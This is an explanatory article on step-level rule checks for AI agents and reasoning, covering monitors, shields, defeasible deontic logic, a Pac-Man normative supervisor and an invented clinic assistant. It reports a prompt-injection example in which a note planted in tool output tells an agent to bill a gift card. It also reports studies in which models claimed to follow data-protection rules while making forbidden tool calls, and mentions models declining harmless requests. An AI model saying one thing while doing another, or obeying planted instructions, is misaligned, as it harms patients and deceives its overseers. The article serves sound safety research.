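# Step-level ethical constraints in neuro-symbolic reasoning systems

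## What is a step-level ethical check?

A step-level ethical check is a rule-based test of a single inference or action by an AI system. The system proposes a step, a separate program checks it against written rules, and the system proceeds only if the step passes. Such checks belong to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with components that work on explicit symbols and rules. Researchers hope that if no single step breaks a rule, the system can neither reason its way to a harmful conclusion nor do harm. They have tried the idea on arcade games, tax law questions and customer-service agents, but only rarely on problems that most people would call ethical.

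A neural network learns statistical regularities from large datasets, so it can handle loosely worded requests and situations nobody described in advance. But its knowledge is stored in billions of numerical weights, which its designers cannot read easily or edit one belief at a time. A symbolic component draws exactly the conclusions that follow from its rules and can show the derivation, but someone has to write the rules first. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez et al., 2026) gives the example of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, in which a network suggests lemmas and the proof language Lean guarantees that the finished proof is correct. The paper also counts language models that call external programs as neuro-symbolic, which includes ordinary AI agents.

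Ethics is harder to divide into checkable steps than mathematics. Lean has a fixed definition of a valid proof, but nobody has an equivalent for instructions like "be empathetic" or "do not escalate conflict". *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) gives these two as examples of instructions that people must translate into criteria a program can evaluate.

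### A clinic's assistant

Take an invented case. A clinic runs an assistant based on a language model, a neural network that produces text. The assistant may read patient records, write summaries and send messages, under three rules:

1. Consent: the assistant must not open a patient's record unless the patient has consented to that use.
2. Outside recipients: the assistant must not send information from a record to anyone outside the clinic.
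3. Emergencies: when a patient's life is in danger, the assistant must give the emergency services the medical information they need, even where the other two rules would forbid it.

The rules on consent and emergencies are ethical, though many countries have also turned them into law. The rule on outside recipients protects confidentiality, but limiting recipients to the clinic's own staff is a business policy, and another clinic might let patients name a relative as a recipient.

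Now a doctor asks the assistant to prepare her for an appointment. The patient has consented to the use of his record for his own care. The assistant takes four steps:

1. It opens the patient's list of medicines.
2. It opens his latest blood results.
3. It writes a half-page summary of both.
4. It sends the summary to the doctor's address at the clinic.

Every step passes. If the doctor had asked for the summary to be sent to her private webmail address, the rule on outside recipients would have stopped the message. If the patient had withdrawn his consent, the run would not have started.

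### Inferences and actions

All four of those steps are actions, but researchers also use "step" for one inference in written reasoning. Language models often work through a problem sentence by sentence before they answer. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks such reasoning by translating each sentence into logic. A solver then tests whether the sentence follows from the earlier ones and the source documents. In the paper's example, a child who is under 21 and lives with a parent qualifies for benefits. A boy born in 2005 lives with his father, and the model concludes that he qualifies in 2023. This conclusion passes, but the solver would flag the opposite one because it contradicts the premises. The rule is a legal one, and the solver tests only the logic.

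An action step is usually a tool call, a structured request that gives a program's name and arguments for other software to execute. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) intercepts each call and releases it only if a written policy allows it.

Inferences and actions need different checks because testing them requires different information. A program tests an inference by comparing sentences with other sentences. To test an action, it needs facts such as whose record this is, who will receive the message, and whether the consent still stands. Suppose the assistant writes in its summary, without evidence, that the patient is too confused to make his own decisions. Every tool call is permitted, so a check on actions alone would not catch this claim. Sankar and colleagues state that their guarantee covers execution, "not the model's reasoning". A logical check should catch the unsupported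 claim, but it would pass a sound inference from the patient's medicines to his HIV status, even if the assistant were about to write to his employer.

Existing models can say they are following a rule while breaking it through their tool calls. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models of early 2026 a set of tools in regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance, and based the list of forbidden calls on each field's laws or professional rules. In one run, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but in the same exchange it called the tools that query and export clinical data, with forbidden parameters. Even with extra instructions to verify authorization first, 219 such cases remained in several thousand runs. This is uncommon in any one run, but it matters for a clinic's assistant because it runs so many times.

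In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) ran matched requests once as plain chat and once with tools available. The forbidden actions included asking for protected health data and sending personal data to an unapproved outside recipient, both of which matter to the clinic. Across five open models, 10 to 52 percent of the harmful requests that a model declined in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the matching run. The low figure makes Command R 7B look safer than it was, because the model called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests and made an unsafe call every time it did. Wording may explain some of the gap between chat and tool use, since the versions with tools named the tools to use. A system prompt with safety reminders narrowed the gap from 63 to 39 percent in the worst model and from 25 to 3 percent in another.

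### Four places where a rule can act

A developer can apply a rule during training, to the input, to each step or to the final output. The rule on outside recipients would look different in each case.

In training, developers reward the model for answers that human raters prefer or that fit a written set of principles. Ramnauth and colleagues credit these methods with gains in helpfulness and in declining bad requests, but the assurance they give is statistical. The training examples are a small sample of all possible conversations, and models also learn to decline harmless requests. The clinic could also put the rule in the assistant's standing instructions or run a classifier on each incoming request, but a harmless request can go wrong later. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, a shopper asks for an ordinary exchange, and an attacker has planted a note in a tool's output telling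 the agent to bill the price difference to a gift card. A filter on the final output would examine the assistant's closing words to the doctor only after the assistant had sent the message.

A step-level check runs after a step is proposed and before it is executed. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) treats this kind of control and text filtering as complementary. That seems right, because the clinic would also want to stop a cruel reply to a frightened patient, and no rule about records or recipients would do that. Some products run checks at several points. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, for example, has separate checks for input, dialogue, retrieval, execution and output.

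### Norms, monitors and refusals

A norm is a rule that states what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted under given conditions. Logicians define the three in terms of one another. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, start from obligation, written O. A prohibition of p is an obligation to bring about not-p:

F(p) ≡ O(¬p)

An action is weakly permitted when there is no obligation to the contrary:

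P(p) ≡ ¬O(¬p)

A strong permission is an explicit exception to a prohibition. The clinic's assistant has only a weak permission to write summaries, because none of the three rules mentions writing. If the clinic added a rule that a partner laboratory may receive blood results, that rule would be a strong permission. Neufeld and colleagues handle such exceptions with defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission in which an exception or a stronger rule can overturn a conclusion.

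Systems differ in how they handle a call that no rule covers. Sankar and colleagues deny a call unless a rule permits it, so their version of the clinic would need a rule allowing summaries. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into checks, allows a call unless a rule forbids it or sets a precondition that the agent has not met. When the people writing the rules overlook something, the doctor goes without a summary under denial by default, whereas a harmful message may get out under permission by default.

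Neufeld and colleagues also hold that ethical and legal norms differ in their source but not in how we reason with them. If they are right, a test on airline refunds is evidence about the mechanism that would enforce the consent rule, though not about whether the rule itself is right.

Grounding means deciding which symbols in the rules are true of the actual situation. The clinic's rule mentions people outside the clinic, but the proposed message contains only an address, so something has to determine whether that address belongs to an outsider. Neufeld and colleagues write such links as norms of the form "x counts as y". In their version of the game Pac-Man, moving north counts as eating a ghost when a vulnerable ghost is within reach to the north. With language-model agents, it also matters where the facts come from. Sankar and colleagues take them from a snapshot of the underlying database,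 so the model cannot satisfy a consent rule by writing that the patient has agreed. This works for consent forms, but it is less clear which database field would hold "this patient's life is in danger".

The trace is the sequence of steps taken so far, with their results. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, permits a call only if the trace with that call added is still the beginning of an allowed sequence. A monitor is the component that reads the trace and returns a verdict on the next step. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor holds the call, computes the state it would lead to, and tests that state against the policy. It then either commits the call or discards it and sends the agent an explanation.

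A shield is a monitor that also blocks or replaces a step that would break a rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted the idea from earlier work on enforcing safety in running systems to agents that learn. Their shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or corrects an unsafe choice afterwards. Their minimum interference requirement means that the shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safe behaviour.

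A refusal is a verdict from the monitor that stops a step. It is different from a model's own reply that it cannot help. A false refusal stops an acceptable step, as when the clinic's monitor mistakes the doctor's new work address for an outside one. Some systems have a third option for uncertain cases. *Agentao* (2026), a software harness for agents, can allow a call, deny it or ask a person.

### From game agents to language models

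Alshiekh and colleagues built their shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and computed each shield from a safety requirement before learning began. Neufeld and colleagues moved from safety to norms with a "normative supervisor", introduced in 2021 and tested more extensively in 2022, that removes forbidden moves from Pac-Man's options. Their rule against eating ghosts is ethical in name only, but the supervisor enforced it effectively. An agent trained to hunt ghosts ate 0.87 of each colour per game without the supervisor; with it, the agent ate about 0.02 and still won 91 percent of its games. By 2025 the same idea had reached language-model agents. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes two systems from that period: AgentSpec, a language for rules with triggers and conditions, and Pro2Guard, which estimates the probability of reaching an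 unsafe state and intervenes beforehand. That November, Feng and colleagues applied logical checks to written reasoning in legal and biomedical questions. Within weeks, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced a service that tests every tool call against a company's own policies. AWSInsider's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy Reaches General Availability* (2026) reported the full release in March. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) returned to ethics with a design in which one module works out what is morally permissible, another pursues the goal, and a guard blocks whatever falls outside the permitted range. In November 2026 Sankar and colleagues added a machine-checked proof that their monitor allows exactly the calls permitted by the policy's formal meaning.

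### The case for step-level checks, and three doubts

The most obvious advantage of a step-level check is that it can stop harm early. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down well before any detector could register a fall. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small hand-written checks on business policies can also raise task success, because a wrong change to a database may make the rest of the task unrecoverable.

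A rule-based refusal also comes with a specific reason from the written policy, unlike a refusal from a model that learned its norms in training. When *NOMOS* blocks a call, it returns the rule and the policy sentence behind it. The agent can use these to plan again, and a doctor or patient who disagrees with the rule knows which sentence to dispute.

The rules are also easy to change. Neufeld and colleagues could switch Pac-Man from a "vegan" rule, which protects both ghosts, to a "vegetarian" one, which protects only the blue ghost, without retraining the agent. Jahn and colleagues describe a more serious, hypothetical revision. Their therapy assistant has a rule to protect private data, including a patient's location. When a patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself, the assistant does nothing because it must keep his location private. A human adviser then adds a rule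 that foreseeable harm must be reported and ranks it above privacy. This takes one line and no retraining, but it happens only after the assistant has failed to report the danger.

That scenario also illustrates the first doubt, that rules are brittle. Jahn and colleagues think it infeasible to list in advance everything a therapist's conduct requires, so they include the adviser. The clinic's three short rules are surely incomplete too. The second doubt, noted by Ramnauth and colleagues, is that checks on actions need precise hand-written specifications and extra computation, and more of both as agents take on more open-ended work. The third is about composition failure, in which every step passes its own check but the sequence produces a harmful result.

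## How does a system reach a verdict on one step?

How serious these doubts are depends on how the check gets from the proposed step to a verdict. The normative supervisor for Pac-Man is a good system to examine because its developers wrote out the logic and tried it under eight sets of rules. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) first ran it for 100 games per test in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and Neufeld and colleagues raised that to 1,000 in the 2022 paper.

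### From a game position to a list of allowed moves

Pac-Man has to eat all the food pellets in a maze while two ghosts move at random. Touching a ghost normally loses the game. But after Pac-Man eats one of the maze's two "power pellets", the ghosts become "scared" and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. A policy learned from practice games predicts the total score that each available move will lead to, and picks the move with the highest predicted score.

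The supervisor works in front of this policy. Before every move it goes through the same stages:

1. A translator turns the state of the game into facts, such as "Pac-Man is at (2,3)" and "the blue ghost is scared".
2. The supervisor combines these facts with its norms and with the linking rules that matter in this position.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which moves are obligatory and which are forbidden.
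4. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the policy picks the best of the rest.
5. If no move is left, the supervisor returns the least bad ones and files a report of the position.

The linking rules are norms of the form "x counts as y", which logicians call constitutive rules. Pac-Man needs them because it has no "eat" action and can only go north, south, east or west, or stop.

Suppose Pac-Man is at (2,3) and a scared ghost is at (2,5). A move north would take Pac-Man to (2,4), where the ghost could arrive at the same moment. One constitutive rule states that a ghost within one cell of (2,4) counts as being in north range. Another states that if a scared ghost is in north range, moving north counts as eating it. Since eating the ghost is forbidden, moving north is forbidden too:

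scared(ghost), inNorthRange(ghost), O(¬eat(ghost)) ⇒ O(¬North)

Neufeld and colleagues chose a cautious reading, under which any move that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost counts as eating it, even though the ghost may go another way. The system therefore refuses some moves unnecessarily, but this matters little in a maze with other routes.

When every move is forbidden, the supervisor compares them. It assumes for each move in turn that the move is obligatory, runs the prover again, and counts the rules that applied and the rules that lost:

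score = applied − defeated

The system passes the moves with the highest score to the policy, which settles any tie. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian author who discussed conflicts among the commands of the Vedas and preferred the norm that clashes with the fewest others. The score is good enough for ghosts, but it counts rules and ignores how much harm a breach does. In the clinic, sending blood results to the wrong address and failing to inform an ambulance crew could each lower the score by one point, and splitting a rule in two would double its weight.

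### Rules that can lose

The supervisor's logic comes from *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012), whose first author, Guido Governatori, also worked on the supervisor. That paper chose defeasible logic partly because a computer can work through it efficiently. The logic has three kinds of rule and a way of ranking them:

- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. Whenever its conditions hold, so does its conclusion.
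- A defeasible rule (⇒) gives its conclusion unless there is evidence to the contrary.
- A defeater (⇝) can block the conclusion of a defeasible rule but cannot establish a conclusion of its own.
- The superiority relation (>) states which of two conflicting rules wins.

To prove that p is obligatory, the prover needs an argument that survives every objection. The proof has three phases:

1. Find a strict or defeasible rule for p whose conditions hold.
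2. Collect every rule for the opposite, ¬p.
3. Rebut each of these, either because its conditions do not hold or because a stronger rule for p applies. Against a defeater, the stronger rule must itself be strict or defeasible.

The same procedure proves prohibitions, with p and ¬p swapped.

Now take the clinic. The assistant proposes to send a patient's list of medicines to the ambulance service. The clinic could write the relevant rules like this:

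- Ambulance: the recipient is the ambulance service → the recipient is outside the clinic
- Outsiders: the message contains record information, and the recipient is outside the clinic ⇒ O(¬send)
- Emergency: the patient's life is in danger, and the ambulance service needs the information ⇒ O(send)
- Emergency > Outsiders

On an ordinary day, the prover can show that sending is forbidden. The message contains record information and the ambulance rule makes the recipient an outsider, so the outsiders rule applies. The only rule in favor of sending is the emergency rule, which doesn't apply because nobody's life is in danger, so the prohibition stands.

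Then the patient collapses. The outsiders rule still applies, but now the emergency rule does too, and no stronger rule against sending is available to rebut it, so the prover can no longer derive the prohibition. It then tries to prove the opposite, that sending is obligatory. This succeeds because the emergency rule supports sending and outranks the outsiders rule, which is the only objection. The same message to the same recipient has gone from forbidden to obligatory because one fact changed. The prover assumes that the patient's life is in danger and does not test whether it is.

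The verdict depends on how the clinic writes its rules. If the clinic made the outsiders rule strict, no emergency could override it. If the clinic forgot to rank the two rules, the prover could establish neither the prohibition nor the duty. Sending would then be weakly permitted, so the assistant would be free to send the list or not, even though the clinic wanted it to act in this situation.

### Permissions and duties after a breach

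A strong permission works differently from the emergency rule. The clinic could write its exception for the partner laboratory as a defeater:

the recipient is the partner laboratory, and the message contains only blood results ⇝ O(send)

The defeater blocks the proof of the prohibition but cannot start a proof of its own, so the prover never derives a duty to send the results, even though the notation looks like one. The assistant may send the results or leave them where they are.

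Deleting the outsiders rule would give the same verdict by leaving a weak permission, but it would also let everyone else outside the clinic receive records. With the defeater, the clinic keeps the general prohibition and has a record of the exception that someone can later find and question.

Some duties, called contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only after another norm has been broken. The standard example is Forrester's paradox. Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Smith does murder Jones, so it seems to follow that he ought to murder Jones gently, although he ought not to murder him at all. A more useful example for the clinic would be a rule that if the assistant has sent a record to the wrong person, it must tell the patient, though telling the patient does not excuse the breach.

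Neufeld and colleagues argue that linear temporal logic, the language in which earlier shields stated their safety requirements, cannot properly express a duty that depends on a violation. They tested their own system with the rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. The test used one position recorded in an earlier game, with a scared ghost to the east and another round a corner to the northwest. No available move was compliant. With the new rule, the supervisor recommended only stopping, because going east or west would have broken both norms and stopping broke one. The mechanism worked in this single case, but they did not run it over a batch of games.

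### What happened in the maze

The main tests used a "hungry" agent, which had learned in 250 practice games that scared ghosts are worth eating. Neufeld and colleagues ran 1,000 games with each set of rules:

| Rules in force | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Vegan: eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.020 |
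| Vegetarian: eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| Vegetarian, and keep out of danger spots | 90.1% | 1,361 | 0.00 / 0.81 |
| Cautious: vegan, and keep off power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Over-cautious: vegan, and keep out of whole areas around them | 0% | −175 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| All-or-nothing: vegan until the first breach, then any ghost | 91.4% | 1,232 | 0.048 / 0.049 |
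| Switch: vegan until the first breach, then that colour only | 90.6% | 1,216 | 0.025 / 0.043 |

The vegan rule lowered the agent's score by about 400 points a game but hardly reduced its wins. Most of the loss was unavoidable, since the rule forbids eating ghosts, which can be worth up to 800 points. The supervisor also helped a "safe" agent that had learned to keep away from ghosts whether they were scared or not. This agent ate about 67 ghosts in 1,000 games on its own and about 20 with the supervisor, with almost the same score.

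Training can achieve similar compliance. Neufeld and colleagues compare their results with an earlier Pac-Man agent that had learned the vegan norm in training. That agent ate 0.03 ghosts per game, while theirs ate 0.02 or 0.043, depending on the policy. So in this game, better compliance is a weaker reason to use the supervisor than having rules that people can read and change.

The hungry vegan agent still ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. The supervisor's reports made it possible to find out why. In nearly every case, Pac-Man was in a corridor or at a corner with a scared ghost on each side. Stopping did not help, because a ghost could walk into Pac-Man. The only other kind of trap was a dead end with a ghost at the mouth, which occurred once in 2,000 games. Neufeld and colleagues proved that these are the only positions in vegan Pac-Man where no move complies. The supervisor had applied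 its rule correctly each time, but Pac-Man was trapped because of earlier moves into the corridor, all of which had passed the supervisor's check.

With the first version of the supervisor, the hungry vegan agent ate no ghosts in a test of 100 games. At the later rate, one would expect about four. The later agent had also trained more, so luck may not fully explain the difference, but 100 games without a violation were weak evidence of full compliance.

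An early test of the vegetarian rule uncovered another problem. If Pac-Man and the blue ghost step onto a power pellet together, the game first makes the ghost scared and then works out who eats whom. The ghost is not yet scared when the supervisor checks the move, so no rule forbids it, and Pac-Man eats the ghost. The rule was fine, but the facts changed between the check and the result. A clinic's assistant could have the same problem if a patient withdrew consent a second after the monitor had looked it up.

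The developers responded by adding a rule against entering the danger spots when a ghost is near. With this rule, no violations occurred in 100 games. But in the longer test of 1,000 games, the better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts with or without the rule, so that test cannot show whether the rule helped.

A more drastic remedy for the vegan agent was to forbid the power pellets, so that the ghosts never became scared and Pac-Man could never eat one. Violations fell to zero, but wins fell nearly to zero as well. Pac-Man does not need the power pellets to win, but avoiding them created four more places where the ghosts could trap it. Worse, the policy did not account for the ban. It kept ranking the blocked move first, and the next best option was sometimes to stand still until a ghost arrived. The over-cautious version blocked cells containing ordinary food, which made winning impossible.

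The last two rows of the table show tests of strong permissions. In both, the supervisor stores the fact that Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, and a defeater lifts some or all of the prohibition for the rest of the game. The all-or-nothing agent broke its rules 55 times but ate 97 ghosts, since every ghost after the first was allowed. The switch agent had 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues think that the first violation had become more rewarding, so the learner drifted into situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. That is plausible, and would be worrying in a more serious setting, but an increase from about 43 violations to 55 or 57 is small enough to be chance.

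*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) later compared this kind of filtering with training an agent on the supervisor's verdicts, and concluded that each has flaws and that they work best together.

### GRACE: from reasons to acts

A developer can define what counts as eating a ghost in a Pac-Man game with five moves and two ghosts, but a language model can send any message, and nobody can list in advance which ones would betray a confidence. GRACE, the design by Jahn and colleagues, tries to keep the moral reasoning general and uses a separate component to connect it to particular acts.

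The moral module starts from reasons, meaning facts that count for or against doing something. Its rules link a type of fact to a type of action:

P(X) ⇒ φ(X)

The module starts with general rules such as "if X is private data, protect X" or "if the patient has expressed the wish X, follow X". It fills in X from the current situation, so the first rule might become "protect this patient's blood results". It then looks for conflicts between reasons and weighs them by rank, without numbers, so that a higher-ranked reason defeats a lower-ranked one. The module outputs a set of permitted action types. If two reasons conflict and the ranking does not settle the matter, the action types they support both stay in the set.

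The decision module contains the agent, which can be a neural network of almost any design. The agent receives the permitted types of act, chooses one and proposes a concrete act, such as a call to a particular number. The guard then tests whether that act falls under a permitted type in the current situation. If it does not, the guard blocks the act and can request another.

This arrangement lets the neural part settle some moral questions. When reasons conflict and neither is ranked above the other, it chooses which to act on, and Jahn and colleagues allow that choice to depend on its own goal as well as the likely effects. In their therapy example, the neural part chooses whether to report a patient who is about to harm himself or to respect his wish that nobody intervene.

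### The same act under different descriptions

The guard performs the hardest task in the design. Jahn and colleagues refer to the philosopher Donald Davidson's point that one movement can be described as moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. Moral rules mostly concern descriptions like "committing murder", but a program has access to something closer to "moving a finger", such as a tool name, an address and a string of text.

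Part of the difficulty is that an action type in GRACE describes a whole course of action, including its effects on the world, while the guard has to decide before the next act. If the doctor's mailbox at the clinic automatically forwards everything to her private webmail, sending her the summary puts record information outside the clinic, even though the address in the tool call is approved. To catch this, the guard would need information about the forwarding. If it had only the information that some staff forward their mail, it would have to work with a probability, and someone would have to decide how much risk still counts as protecting the data. Jahn and colleagues accept that the match may be "probabilistic at best" in some applications. They suggest writing action types in a temporal logic and generating the guard from them, but leave the details to later work.

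Their paper argues from illustrative cases and contains no measurements. It mentions two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and a planned fuller evaluation. A master's thesis by one of the co-authors, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), reports some results for the reinforcement-learning approach. Its agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge in a simple grid world. If the agent bumps into someone on the bridge, that person may fall into the river. Another person walks along the shore and can fall in without the agent's involvement. The agent's rules, unlike Pac-Man's, are ethical in the full sense, though its world is tiny.

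The agent started without any moral rules. A program standing in for a human judge corrected it, case by case, until it had learned that it should not push people off the bridge, that it should rescue people from the water, and that rescue comes first. In 1,000 test runs it delivered every package and made 631 rescues, one for each run in which someone ended up in the water. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times. It detected a conflict between its two duties in exactly 44 runs, which suggests that it pushed people only when rescue took priority.

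The agent followed its rules faithfully, but the pushes were unnecessary, because in this version of the world it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. A comparison agent, trained on a single reward that combined delivery, rescue and not pushing, learned to do this and finished its 1,000 runs with 874 rescues and no pushes. It had also learned where the person would fall in and went there to wait, so it was partly exploiting a quirk of the test. Dargasz defends the ranking by arguing that the judge did not know how long a person could stay afloat. Even so, a fixed ranking of two duties does not let the agent wait a moment and fulfill both unless somebody adds that option.

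The thesis also contains direct evidence of the matching problem. The judge's rules treated any movement onto an occupied bridge as a violation. The network that guarded the bridge had been trained with penalties for actual pushes, so it let the agent walk onto an occupied bridge as long as the agent did not bump into anyone. For rescues, the judge's rules required the agent to save whoever had fallen in first, but the agent went to the nearest person. In both cases the agent had derived the right duty, but the judge issued corrections because the agent's movements did not fulfill that duty under the judge's rules.

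A more serious failure occurred when Dargasz changed the map without retraining the agent. The agent had trained on a map with two bridges and a person who always stood on the left one. Dargasz moved this person to the right bridge, where the guarding network did not recognise the danger. In 1,000 runs, the agent pushed the person into the river 438 times and never detected a conflict between its duties.

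## Can rules check the steps of written reasoning?

Pac-Man's moves and the delivery agent's steps are actions whose positions a program can read off a map. Written reasoning consists of sentences, so a program first has to translate each one into something a solver can test. VeriCoT, the system behind the earlier example of the boy who qualifies for benefits, does this one visible formula at a time, but it tests only logic. Other researchers have tried similar solvers on moral questions, with less clear results.

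### From a sentence to a formula

VeriCoT keeps a list of established statements, which is empty at the start. Feng and colleagues designed it to handle every sentence of a model's reasoning in the same way:

1. A language model translates the sentence into first-order logic, a formal language for objects, their properties and their relations. If the existing vocabulary is too small, the model adds new terms and tries again.
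2. A solver called Z3 tests whether the established statements imply the opposite of the sentence. If they do, the sentence fails.
3. The solver tests whether the established statements imply the sentence itself. If they do, the sentence passes and joins the list.
4. If they imply neither, the language model looks for missing premises in the question, the source document or common sense. It drops any that conflict with the list, and the solver tries again.

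Take the sentence "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". The list already contains Charlie's birth year, 2005, but nothing that connects birth years with ages. The language model supplies the connection from common sense:

∀x, y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

Now the solver can derive the sentence, and both the premise and the sentence join the list.

A sentence that fails gets one of three labels:

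- Contradiction: the established statements imply the opposite. In one biomedical answer, a model wrote that a channel in cell membranes lets through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and then that large drug molecules pass through it. Those molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons.
- Ungrounded: VeriCoT finds no premises that would support the sentence. In a puzzle about animals, a model correctly noted that the mouse eats the tiger, but added that no other animal eats anything.
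- Untranslatable: the sentence does not fit the part of logic that VeriCoT supports. A model working on a tax question wrote that there "might be jurisdictional implications", which states only a possibility.

The sentence about the mouse is false, because the puzzle also states that the rabbit eats the dog. But no earlier step had used that fact, so it was not on the list, and VeriCoT reported missing support instead of a contradiction. The same gap could matter in the clinic. If a patient has withdrawn consent and the assistant's reasoning never mentions it, a later step that assumes consent would not contradict anything on the list.

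### What a pass is worth

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and US tax law, with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the material was ethical. The last column below follows from their published rates:

| Material | Chains tested | Chains that passed | Right answers among passes | Right answers among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 400 | 45.2% | 94.1% | about 61% |
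| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 340 | 25.3% | 84.3% | about 80% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 367 | 15.2% | 87.0% | about 79% |

A pass is good evidence that a puzzle answer is right, but it adds little for tax law. Only about 56 tax chains passed, so the gap between 87 and 79 percent could be due to chance. A system that withheld the answer from every failed chain would have held back 85 percent of the tax answers, most of them correct. Some of those correct answers rested on a bad step, so not all of them would count as false refusals. Still, a clinic or tax office could not work with a system that withheld so many answers.

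When Feng and colleagues showed the model its errors and let it rewrite its reasoning, the pass rates rose to 60, 33 and 25 percent. Accuracy changed by less than two points in each case, and it fell on the puzzles. In the tax example above, the model passed by deleting the unneeded sentence about jurisdiction. That is a fair repair, but it shows that a model can raise its pass rate by writing less.

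VeriCoT also runs only after the model has finished the whole chain, including the answer. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests each step as the model writes it and sends the model back to rewrite any step that scores too low. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy rose from 71 to 78 percent across eight benchmarks, which include the same tax law questions but no ethics questions. On one of the eight, a set of logic exam questions, the share of steps that failed verification fell from 46 to 16 percent, but accuracy also fell, from 62 to 55 percent.

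A solver does not check whether its premises are true. Feng and colleagues note that VeriCoT might list "the sky is purple" as a premise the argument needs, and the argument would then pass. They added a second language model to evaluate the premises, and it accepted 84 percent of the common-sense premises on tax law. This part of the check therefore relies on a neural network again.

*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checks the facts and rules a model proposes before the solver uses them. Each needs support in a source, and the model may not enter an intermediate conclusion as if it were a fact from the source. On questions about contracts, rechecking the source removed a quarter of the wrong answers that one model, DeepSeek, had reached on two separate readings, but the system also answered fewer questions. Most of the gain in accuracy on long derivations came from using a program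 to derive the conclusions. Checking the proposed facts and rules mainly helped the system abstain when it should.

### Solvers on moral questions

The first attempt to do something like this for ethics is a little older. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, built a system called Logic-Explainer on GPT-3.5. Given a sentence such as "I crushed the frog", the model guesses which moral norm the act violates and explains why. A backward-chaining solver then starts from the violation and works back towards facts that would prove it. The researchers wrote the moral rules themselves, for instance:

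violatesPhysicalCare(X, Y) ← physicalHarm(X), animal(Y)

Here the solver does apply an ethical rule. For the frog, the model supplied the facts that crushing is compression, that compression is a pushing force and that a frog is an animal. None of these facts is about harm, so the solver matched "pushing force" to "physical harm" by comparing their meanings. It treats two terms as a match if their similarity exceeds 0.5, and these scored 0.82. The verdict is right, but a massage also applies a pushing force, so the same steps could lead the solver to rule against someone who massages a dog.

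If the solver finds no proof, or proves a different violation from the one the model guessed, the system drops the unused facts and asks the model for missing premises and a new guess. After three rounds, 65.1 percent of explanations were valid on 166 easier statements and 55.2 percent on 145 harder ones, compared with 22.9 and 10.3 percent for ordinary step-by-step prompting. An explanation counted as valid if the solver and the model identified the same violation, even if it was the wrong one, as it often was. Accuracy in identifying the violation rose only from 54.5 to 57.6 percent on the easier statements and from 54.1 to 59.1 percent on the harder ones. Because the task was to explain why an act was wrong, the study didn't measure how often the method would find a violation in an acceptable act.

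Logic-Explainer had no operator for "ought", and neither does first-order logic. If the clinic writes that the assistant is obliged to send a report, first-order logic does not yield that the assistant is permitted to send it, unless someone adds this as a separate axiom. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, asked whether a better-suited logic would help. They let a language model translate the same arguments into four logics and had a theorem prover check each version. One was first-order logic. The second, called KD, is a simple logic of obligation with the missing axiom built in:

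O(p) → P(p)

The other two are deontic logics that can also express duties arising after a breach. Defeasible deontic logic, which the Pac-Man supervisor uses, was not among them.

The test set contained 103 arguments, 47 of them typical of bioethics. In one, a patient who is severely confused by fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. The premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good, and the conclusion to be proved is that one ought to treat him. GPT-4o with KD did best, finding proofs for 80 of the 103 arguments (77.67 percent). First-order logic did worst overall but best on everyday common sense. The two richer deontic logics led to more syntax errors.

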